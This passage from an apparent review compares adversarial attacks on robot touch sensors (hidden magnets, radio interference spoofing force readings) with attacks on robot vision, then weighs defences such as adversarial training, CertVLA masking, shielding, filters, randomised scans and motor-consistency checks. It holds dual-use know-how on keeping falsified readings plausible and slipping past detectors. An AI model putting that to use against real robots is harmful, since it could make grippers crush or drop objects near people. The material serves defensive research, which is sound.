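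Attackers of robot vision have also largely stopped trying to make their changes invisible. *Hidden in Plain Sight* limits the patch to a small region but doesn't otherwise restrict its content. The method starts from normal-looking patches and keeps them looking natural, so a person may see the patch without suspecting anything.

For touch, two conditions could replace invisibility: the readings have to be physically plausible, and their cause has to stay hidden. The attacker's problem then becomes

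$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{H}}\; L\big(\tau+b(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau+b(c)\in\mathcal{P}_t.$$

Here $c$ is the physical cause, such as a radio signal or a magnet, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the causes that people nearby would not notice. The cause adds a false reading $b(c)$ to the true reading $\tau$, and $L$ measures the resulting harm. $\mathcal{P}_t$ contains the readings that a real contact could produce at time $t$. Unlike a fixed limit on pixels, this set changes from moment to moment. A force of 2 newtons is normal during a grasp but impossible when the fingers are 5 cm from the object.

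Li, Zheng and colleagues define spoofing as presenting a sensor with false but physically plausible signals. One of their examples is an attack on satellite navigation that makes the reported position drift slowly. The equivalent in touch would be a false force that grows no faster than the force in a real grasp.

The published attacks on touch vary widely in how well they meet the plausibility condition. The pad's reading of 173 kg is too large to be believable. A stripe of false pressure may have a believable total force but an unnatural shape. The magnets' false force of 4.2 newtons was more plausible, because it was well within the sensor's range of 0 to 25 newtons and grew as the gripper closed, much as a real force would. However, when the magnets raised the reading, the false force appeared about 0.9 seconds before the fingers would normally have touched the carton, which made its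 timing implausible. Wang and colleagues argue that a radio attacker could adjust the false force in real time to keep it believable, but they did not test this against a detector.

An attacker who falsifies a robot's touch readings has to keep them plausible only if the robot checks for plausibility. A gripper without such a check may act on a reading of 173 kg as readily as on one of 200 g. An attack on images is limited even if the model's designers never thought about security, because a person looking at the image could notice the change.

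The other condition, that the cause must be hidden, applies in any case. A transmitter under a table meets it, and a magnet under a label might too. A probe held less than 1 cm from a moving fingertip would be much harder to hide.

### Comparing the number of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that shifting all $n$ inputs of a linear model by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes its score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 320 by 240 pixels has $320\times240\times3 = 230{,}400$ inputs, 6,400 times as many as a pressure pad of 6 by 6 taxels, which has 36.

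If the average weight is 0.001 in both models and the attacker shifts each input by 1% of its range, the score changes by about 2.3 for the image but only 0.00036 for the pad. To get the same effect on the pad, the attacker would have to shift every taxel by 64 times its full range, which is impossible.

But the two models are unlikely to have the same weights. A model with only 36 inputs needs larger weights to produce scores over a similar range. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of inputs $n$ grows, as they roughly do at the start of training in many fully connected networks, the image attacker's advantage falls from 6,400 to $\sqrt{6{,}400} = 80$. If they shrink in proportion to $1/n$, the advantage disappears. The ratio of input counts, 6,400, therefore doesn't mean that images are 6,400 times as vulnerable.

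A deliberate change is more effective than random noise of the same size by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 480 for the image but only 6 for the pad. A tactile model that copes well with random noise may therefore have a larger safety margin against attacks than an image model that does the same. This assumes that the random errors are independent, but drift can push many taxels in the same direction.

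The input count also depends on how much data the model receives at once. If a model takes 50 successive readings from the pad, it has 1,800 touch inputs, and a single image has only 128 times as many. Extra cameras raise that ratio. *LuxTac* (2026) describes a learned policy that receives 16 taxel readings as a plain list alongside a camera image. If the image had 320 by 240 pixels, there would be 14,400 colour values for every taxel reading. But such policies usually compress the image before combining it with other data, so the imbalance inside the network is much smaller.

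Physical attackers can't set every input separately, either. A patch covers only part of the picture, but the patches in the table still have 147 and 208 times as many adjustable colour values as the pad has taxels. The restriction is much tighter in touch. Wang and colleagues could vary the frequency and power of their radio signal and the strength, timing, length and repetition rate of its pulses, but they could not choose a value for each taxel. An equal shift on every taxel doesn't change a classifier's score if half the weights are positive and half are negative, all of the same size.

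For measuring force, though, this crude control is enough. Software finds the total force by adding up the taxel readings, so each reading has a weight of 1. The worst possible change therefore moves all the readings in the same direction, as uniform radio interference does, and the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient to find it.

### Deceiving a measurement and deceiving a model

When a robot films a table with an adversarial patch on it, the camera usually records the scene correctly. A person looking at the same image would still recognise the bowl or bottle next to the patch. The model draws the wrong conclusion even though the image contains the information needed for the right one, so a better model could, in principle, ignore the patch.

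The attacks on touch mostly work at an earlier stage, by making the sensor data wrong. Suppose a fingertip sensor measures only a single force. If the true force is 0.5 newtons and a magnet adds 1 newton to the reading, the result is the same as for a real force of 1.5 newtons. No program can distinguish the two cases from that number alone. It needs other evidence, such as the pattern across many taxels, earlier readings or the load on the motor.

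The experiments support this distinction, because several of the systems that were fooled had no neural network to exploit. In the magnet experiments, the robot arm and the humanoid compared the measured force with fixed limits, as did the hand that crushed a paper cup under radio interference. The slip detector in *GhostTac* computed an average position and checked whether it was moving. All of these programs worked as designed on the numbers they received.

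Only two of the attacks on touch involved learned models. Kong and colleagues used a random forest, which failed when the readings left the range it had learned. Wang and colleagues attacked a neural network that classified materials, searching for false pressure readings that would increase its error. Their experiment comes closest to an adversarial attack as the term is used for images, but it also relied on false measurements.

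A false measurement can also look like an ordinary fault. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a laser scanner. The same is true of touch. Engineers at Melexis, who were studying stray fields rather than attacks, made a robot hand drop or crush a balloon with a plain magnet. An optimised patch that fools a vision model is very unlikely to appear by accident, although any odd square can confuse the model to some extent. Investigators who find the patch or the magnet have evidence of an attack, but a radio attacker can take the transmitter away, and the dropped object may then look like the result of a faulty sensor.

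### Where the gap narrows

These differences partly reflect what researchers have tried so far. Attackers can also corrupt a camera's measurements, as Lu and colleagues demonstrated on robots in *Phantom Menace*. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that projects ghost traffic signals in infrared light, which a camera records but people can't see. In another attack, carefully timed light patterns make a drone's depth cameras detect an obstacle that doesn't exist. Like the attacks on touch, these attacks have a hidden cause and produce a false measurement.

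Some attacks on sensors other than cameras work more like the touch attacks than printed patches do. Researchers have used patterned surfaces to control how radar waves reflect, so that a radar measures its surroundings incorrectly. Like a hidden magnet, such a surface needs no power and can stay in place after the attacker leaves. Electromagnetic interference has also disrupted the link between a drone's motion sensor and its flight controller, much as it disrupted the data line of a pressure sensor in *GhostTac*.

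Some robots now process touch with software made for images. Jing and colleagues tested a policy that takes eight successive images from a camera-based touch sensor on each of two fingers. It arranges the 16 images in a four-by-four grid and passes the grid to the same image encoder that processes the ordinary camera pictures. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a compact set of numbers.

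Systems that share an encoder could also share its weaknesses. Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used image encoder affects every system built on it. They describe a program, trained on 400 million images without labels, that generates adversarial changes, which fooled several encoders and commercial systems. Nobody appears to have tried this on tactile images, which look quite different from photographs, but an attacker might be able to build on this work.

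Other designs combine touch and vision differently. *Tac2Pix* (2026) converts touch into a map aligned with the camera image, so the policy receives both in the same spatial form. The *LuxTac* policy uses taxel readings directly, without computing an explicit force. An attack on it would have to falsify the readings in a way that makes the network respond badly. This could be harder than defeating a force limit with false readings, but it could also be easier, because the policy learns each task from only 50 demonstrations and may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar readings.

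A policy with two senses also gives an attacker two targets. Wang and colleagues suggest blinding the camera so that the robot has to rely on falsified touch, but this might stop the robot from doing its task at all. In *Tac2Pix*, one method of combining the senses scored 71.9% on a pick-and-place task with a clear view and 13.2% when a black mask covered important parts of the picture, even though its touch data were genuine. An attacker who wanted the robot to crush something would have to leave it enough vision to reach the object.

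Printed patches give a physical attacker far more detailed control over a robot's vision than any published attack gives over touch. This gap would narrow most if an attacker could control the images from camera-based fingertips in detail. For an attacker without access to the robot's software, the closest equivalent to a printed patch would be a pattern of ridges on the object, with many independently chosen heights, but no one has published a demonstration of this.

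### Touch in surveys of embodied AI security

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car. Surveys of its security from 2026 cover cameras and navigation sensors much more than touch. The perception chapter in the May 2026 survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues has sections on vision, hearing, spatial perception, motion and combinations of senses, but none on touch. Its overview of adversarial attacks on vision lists 29 methods. A separate overview lists 20 attacks on motion and distance sensors, of which six target satellite navigation, six target radar, four target inertial sensors and four target ultrasonic sensors.

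In February 2026, Ma, Guo and colleagues listed vision, audio, laser scanning and the robot's sense of its own position and movement as examples of what a robot perceives. They mentioned robots that use excessive force, but only because the robots misunderstood an instruction such as "move quickly". In September, Feng, Zhang and colleagues introduced the problem of sensor spoofing with examples from laser scanners and satellite navigation.

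Timing partly explains this imbalance. Kong and colleagues presented their attack in June, *GhostTac* appeared in August, and Zhang and colleagues presented theirs in November. The surveys from February and May came too early to cover any of the three, and the September survey was already under review when *GhostTac* came out. The imbalance therefore reflects how new the research is more than how serious the threat is.

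Li, Zheng and colleagues divide sensor attacks into spoofing, which creates false readings, and jamming, which prevents useful ones. Attacks on touch would fit easily into these categories. *GhostTac* includes both kinds, and the hidden magnets would belong with the patterned radar surfaces. Their list of real-world dangers would need a larger change. The dangers listed for sensor attacks are navigation failure, loss of situational awareness and system malfunction, which suit vehicles and drones better than a robot hand holding a glass bottle or a person's arm.

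## Which defences carry over from vision and which touch needs of its own

Most defences for robot vision assume that the camera records the scene correctly and try to improve how the model interprets it. This can help with touch where a learned model interprets the readings, but it can't restore a force reading that a magnet or radio signal has already changed. Kong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues suggest defences against their own attacks on touch but tested none of them. The evidence on defending touch therefore comes mostly from robot vision, circuit design and calculation.

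### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. It puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The inner step is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss $J$ on a training example. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered example.

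Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 30 such classifiers labelled an average of 73.1% of unaltered images correctly, 8.5 percentage points less than ordinary classifiers with the same architecture. Their accuracy was 46.7% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories, the average loss on unaltered images was 14.0 points for the ten models that Bunzel could match exactly with ordinary ones. If the weight classifier in *Phantom Force* lost 8.5 points from its recall of 95%, it would miss nearly three times as many weights.

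The cost can be much smaller for robots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, adversarially trained the part of a VLA that processes images. They then asked whether a robot could borrow this protection from other tasks. For each source task $i$, they subtracted the original parameters from the adversarially trained ones to get an update $\Delta_i$, and added the average of two updates to a model for a different task. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled and their average was about a quarter shorter than a typical single update. The researchers therefore stretched it back to that length:

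$$\Delta = \frac{r}{\|\bar{\Delta}\|}\,\bar{\Delta},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update and $r$ is the average length of the individual updates.

The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT completed simulated tasks. The updates came from the Spatial and Object suites. The fixed patches targeted the original model, while the new patches targeted each defended model.

| Suite and defence | No attack | Fixed patches | New patches |
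|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, none | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, trained on Goal | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, borrowed | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, none | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, trained on Long | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, borrowed | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

The borrowed defence worked almost as well as training on the task itself, and it hardly affected performance when there was no attack. But the Long results show how much testing with fixed patches can overstate the protection. On a real arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks, printed patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the borrowed defence raised it to 45.8%.

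The protection also depended heavily on the type of attack. On the older OpenVLA model, the borrowed defence raised task success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% against the kind of patch used in training, but only to 2.0% against patches that disrupt the model's attention. With updates from a defence designed for attention attacks, task success was about 72% against both kinds of patch.

For touch, researchers would first need realistic attacked readings to train on. They are easy to simulate, for example by adding the same false pressure to every taxel, sweeping a stripe across the array or using a map of a magnet's effects. A classifier might then learn to rely on features that survive the attack, such as differences between neighbouring taxels. But training can't recover a force that can no longer be inferred from the readings. In that case, a policy could at best learn to rely less on touch,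 which would lose some of its benefit.

Reusing one sensor's defence on another would also be harder in touch than in vision. Jinquan Zhang and colleagues could combine updates only from image encoders with the same architecture and starting parameters. Tactile sensors have no common data format, so an update for a magnetic fingertip would be useless for a pressure pad. Camera-based fingertips that share an image encoder seem the best candidates for sharing defences.

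### What CertVLA guarantees

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output beyond a bound. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for VLAs. It covers any single patch or altered texture that fits inside a square of a set size in each camera image, whatever its pattern or position, even if it moves between decisions.

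The defence hides parts of the image behind blank squares called masks. Their spacing ensures that at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is, but the software doesn't know which one. It therefore applies a first mask $i$ and records the model's action $A_i$. It then adds each possible second mask $j$ in turn and records the new action $A_{ij}$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it accepts $A_i$ only if

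$$d(A_{ij}, A_i) \le \tau\,Q_{ij} \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two actions. $Q_{ij}$ is a large but normal difference for that pair of masks in attack-free runs, and $\tau$ is a tolerance for all pairs. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so an accepted action is always close to an action that the patch could not have influenced. If no first mask passes, the robot still acts, but the run loses its certificate.

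The table shows results under attack, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. A certified success is a completed task in which every decision passed the test.

| Model | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
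| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with a patch. The defence raised the four to six, three of them with a certificate. With so few trials, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

The certificate covers only how close the robot's actions are to patch-free ones. It implies that the robot completes its task only if the task succeeds whenever all the actions are this close. Hui Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that at least half of attack-free runs should pass, which is a low bar. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow larger deviations.

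The defence also takes a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings in the study, each decision needs at least 66 runs of the model and can need more than 4,000. A tactile network may be small enough to run that many times, but a gripper that reads its sensor 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds to process each reading.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a whole tactile array

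CertVLA works because an adversarial patch leaves most of the image untouched. Radio interference can add false pressure to every taxel, and only a mask over the entire array would hide it. The software could still issue a certificate, because every fully masked reading leads to the same action, but the robot would be working without touch. The method could protect against a magnet that affects only a few taxels or a narrow stripe of false pressure, though an attacker could get around it by widening the stripe.

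Research on falsified sensors in control systems describes the same problem more generally. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) gives a condition for recovering the true state of a noise-free system when up to $q$ sensors may be false: the remaining sensors must still determine the state after the removal of any $2q$ of them. If $m$ sensors all measure the same force, this means

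$$m \ge 2q+1,$$

so the honest sensors have to outnumber the false ones. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) illustrates what happens otherwise with five sensors. One reading fits two possible states, two readings fit only the first state and two fit only the second. If two sensors may be false, either state could be the true one.

A pad with 36 taxels could therefore tolerate at most 17 false readings, even if every taxel measured the same force. Each taxel actually measures a different spot, which leaves less redundancy. Using the median instead of the average doesn't help against a uniform offset, because both shift by the full amount. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes methods that can recover the state under certain conditions when more than half of the sensors give false readings. But a steady offset on every taxel can look exactly like a firmer grip,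 so the robot needs evidence from outside the array to tell them apart.

### Keeping radio interference out of the circuit

Radio interference is easiest to stop before it reaches the amplifier, where the transistors turn it into a steady false force reading. Wang and colleagues discuss shielding, filters and differential circuits. They conclude that their countermeasures "significantly reduce the risk", but they report no measurements to support this.

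A shield is a conductive enclosure that keeps out radio waves. A data cable is fairly simple to wrap, but the sensing array is harder to enclose because it has to bend and register contact through its cover. Wang and colleagues used foil to isolate parts of a sensor in their experiments, and they consider shielding effective but often impractical and insufficient. Aluminium foil would also not protect against a hidden magnet, because a steady magnetic field passes through it.

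A filter has to sit in front of the amplifier. An ideal first-order low-pass filter with cutoff frequency $f_c$ passes roughly $f_c/f$ of a signal's amplitude when the signal's frequency $f$ is far above $f_c$. With a cutoff of 1 MHz, only a thousandth of a 1 GHz signal's amplitude would pass. The false force grows with the square of the amplitude, so it would fall to a millionth. Real first-order filters often fail at such frequencies because of unwanted capacitance in their parts, so designers need filters made for radio frequencies.

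The square law makes even moderate protection worthwhile. The false readings on the robot palm averaged 2,130 g per taxel, while 7 g would make the hand drop a plastic bottle. Cutting the amplitude to an eighteenth would reduce the false reading to

$$\frac{2{,}130\ \text{g}}{18^2} \approx 6.6\ \text{g},$$

just below the threshold. To compensate, an attacker would need 324 times the power at the same distance. This assumes that the square law still held at the strongest interference in the experiment.

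A differential circuit measures the difference between two complementary signals, so interference that reaches both equally cancels out. A small imbalance leaves some of it behind. If one line picks up 10 millivolts and the other 9, the steady shifts they cause are in the ratio 100 to 81, because the shift scales with the square of the voltage. Subtracting one from the other leaves about a fifth of the larger shift. Magnetic sensors that subtract outside fields have a similar weakness, since they can remove only the part that all detectors share.

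Another option is to raise the voltage the array applies to its taxels. Doubling it doubles the signal from real pressure but leaves the interference the same, so the false force falls by half. In the 3-metre test, this would have brought the total error below the 2.24 kg needed to squeeze the bottle visibly. However, the amplifier must handle the larger signal, and an attacker could offset the change by doubling the power.

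### Unpredictable scans and impossible contacts

A pressure array supplies the voltage it measures, so it can run a check that an ordinary camera can't. Wang and colleagues suggest varying this voltage at random, because a false signal from outside would not follow the variations. In the simplest version, the array would leave its lines unpowered at random moments. The amplifier's output should then be zero, and the software could measure any other reading as interference and subtract it. An attacker who transmitted only while the lines were live could still avoid the check. The permanent magnet inside a magnetic sensor can't be switched off, so the method wouldn't reveal a hidden magnet.

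Wang and colleagues also propose randomising the scan timing, which would stop an attacker from aiming at a particular line. If an array scans eight lines in a new random order each time and the attacker always transmits during the third time slot, the false pressure jumps from line to line, and each line receives an eighth of it on average. This would disrupt the moving stripe that faked a slip, but it would not affect the grasping attack, which needed no timing.

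The software could also look for patterns of pressure that no real contact makes. A stripe from one edge of the array to the other would be suspicious if the robot were holding a small bottle. Uniform false pressure would be more obvious, because the bottle touches only 6 to 10 of the palm's 112 taxels and the others should read nearly zero. The software could estimate the false pressure by averaging the readings from those other taxels.

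Lowered readings are harder to detect by checking untouched taxels. If the sensor can't report less than zero, the untouched taxels stay at zero while the others fall, and the result looks like a lighter grip. In the 3-metre test, Wang and colleagues calculated the total error from only the taxels that touched the bottle, which suggests that the others did not contribute. The check would therefore protect better against drops than against crushing. It would also fail when a flat object covers the entire array, and it can't work on a sensor with a single taxel.

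### Comparing touch with the motor

A consistency check compares a tactile reading with independent evidence of contact. Zhang and colleagues propose one as a defence against hidden magnets, but it is untested. The robot would accept a rise in measured force only if another sign of contact appeared within a short time, such as a rise in motor current or joint torque, a slower closing speed or a blocked movement. If the motor was working hard and the fingers had slowed while the sensor showed little force, the robot would stop squeezing. A mismatch that lasted for several readings could trigger an alarm or a cautious backup mode.

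The check should be good at detecting contacts that don't exist. When the humanoid withdrew its hand before touching the vase, nothing was resisting the arm, so the joint torque should not have matched the sensor reading. Verifying the amount of force is much harder.

Suppose the motor current reveals the grip force only to within 1 newton, an assumed figure. The check then has to tolerate differences of up to 1 newton, or it would reject some genuine readings. If a magnet adds 0.8 newtons and the motor estimate happens to be exact, the false reading passes. The gripper in the carton experiment kept its readings between 1.3 and 2 newtons, so the true force $F$ would be

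$$1.3-0.8 = 0.5 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 2-0.8 = 1.2.$$

The permitted band is only 0.7 newtons wide, so if the magnet adds a false 0.8 newtons to a reading within the band, the true force is below the band. If the magnet lowered the reading by the same amount, the true force would be between 2.1 and 2.8 newtons.

Errors in the motor estimate can help either the robot or the attacker. If the estimate is 0.5 newtons too low, it differs from the raised reading by 1.3 newtons and the check detects the attack. If it is 1 newton too high, a false force of 2 newtons passes. In general, the largest false force that can pass is twice the motor estimate's maximum error. The estimate would have to be accurate to 0.35 newtons to keep that force within the width of the band.

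Real motor estimates can be much worse than the assumed 1 newton. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of the force on a soft gripper were off by an average of 4.20 newtons when based on motor current, and 0.91 newtons when based on a camera that watched the gripper bend. The comparison used only three recordings of one gripper, but the average motor-current error equals the false force that Zhang and colleagues produced with a single magnet, so a check based on that motor current could easily miss their attack.

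Finger design also affects the estimate. *Nori A3* (2026) explains that with rigid fingers, the current jumps when the gripper meets an object, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of the gripper's own inertia. With soft fingers, the current rises gradually. Either way, the current gives only one value for the whole gripper, so it can't show where the false pressure is or verify a shear reading.

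Even an imprecise check limits the damage. If the motor estimate is always within 1 newton of the true force, no false force above 2 newtons can pass, and the true grip force stays below 4 newtons as long as the controller keeps its reading in the band. This is a simple certified defence that limits the size of the false force instead of the area it covers. A fixed limit on motor current, like the one in the Nori A3 robot, also restricts how hard the gripper can squeeze, whatever the tactile reading. But the limit has to suit the object, because a gripper that can hold a heavy tool can usually crush a paper cup.

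Radio interference might also affect the motor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier attacks on the signals that drive servo motors, so a check against radio attacks shouldn't rely on the motor data being safe.

### Fusion with vision

Chen and colleagues estimated force with a camera and no tactile sensor, so a robot could use a camera to check its tactile readings. *PredTac* (2026) describes policies that predict touch and use the prediction in place of a measurement. On three real tasks, these policies did better than a vision-only policy and came close to one with a real sensor. A robot could compare such predictions with its actual readings. It could also do without a tactile sensor, which would remove that target, but an attacker could then distort its force estimates through the camera.

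A robot that detects false touch data needs a way to continue without it. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) presents a model that detects a corrupted input, discards it and fills in the missing information from the other inputs. In its demonstration, force and depth data made up for corrupted camera images. A defence for touch would need to use vision to make up for corrupted touch data.

The policy also has to cope with the missing input. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by repeatedly removing whichever input it relied on most. In tests, they blanked all of its cameras at random for 10% of its decisions. An ordinary policy's successes fell from 14 of 30 trials to 2, while the new policy succeeded in 15 of 30 with or without the interruptions. The choice of input mattered,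 because a policy trained with inputs removed at random succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials even with all cameras working.

The same training might help robots that do worse after losing touch than robots that never had it. However, it teaches a policy to handle missing readings, not undetected false ones. A policy that relies mostly on vision would also rarely practise without touch, because the training removes the dominant input.

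Combining vision and touch earlier can make touch features more stable. In *WiTac* (2026), adding wrist-camera images reduced the effect of random tactile noise on the model's internal features by 36 to 44%. That noise was not designed to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to attacks.

Fusion helps least where the camera can't see the contact. Wang and colleagues point to material recognition and to work in spaces hidden from the camera, where touch largely determines what the robot does. A camera may show that the fingers surround an object but not whether they press with 1 newton or 2, especially if the fingers and object are rigid. A robot that rejected false touch readings would avoid acting on them, but it would still usually fail at a task that depends on touch, like the tube insertion that Wang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra.

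When Li, Lou and colleagues switched off touch, the policies they tested also differed greatly in how much they needed it. Designers therefore can't assume that adding fusion will protect every policy. A policy that works well without touch gives the robot a good fallback, but a robot whose policy depends on touch may have to stop and ask for help.

### Immunity tests and safety standards

Manufacturers test electronic products for electromagnetic compatibility, which includes immunity to interference. In a typical radiated immunity test, a laboratory exposes the device to radio fields of a set strength over a range of frequencies and checks that it keeps working acceptably. The test simulates the radio environment where people will use the product, such as a home or factory, but not an attacker who looks for the most damaging frequency and then increases the power or moves closer.

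Passing such a test gives limited protection because the error grows with the square of the interference strength. A sensor with a harmless error of 5 g at the test strength would have an error of 20 g at twice that strength and 500 g at ten times. All 15 commercial sensors in *GhostTac* responded to interference, so any tests they had passed did not make them immune. Radio immunity tests also don't cover a small permanent magnet at the point of contact.

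Robot safety standards have begun to consider attackers. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a session for safety professionals, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among the main topics. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes "Protection against corruption" among its essential health and safety requirements.

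A manufacturer might apply such rules mainly to networks and software, but a hidden magnet bypasses both. To cover touch, a threat assessment would have to include people who can get near the robot with a transmitter and people who can handle objects before the robot does. The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover many of the robots that work around the public, because its scope excludes medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots. It would therefore not apply to the hospital robot that Wang and colleagues imagine as a target.
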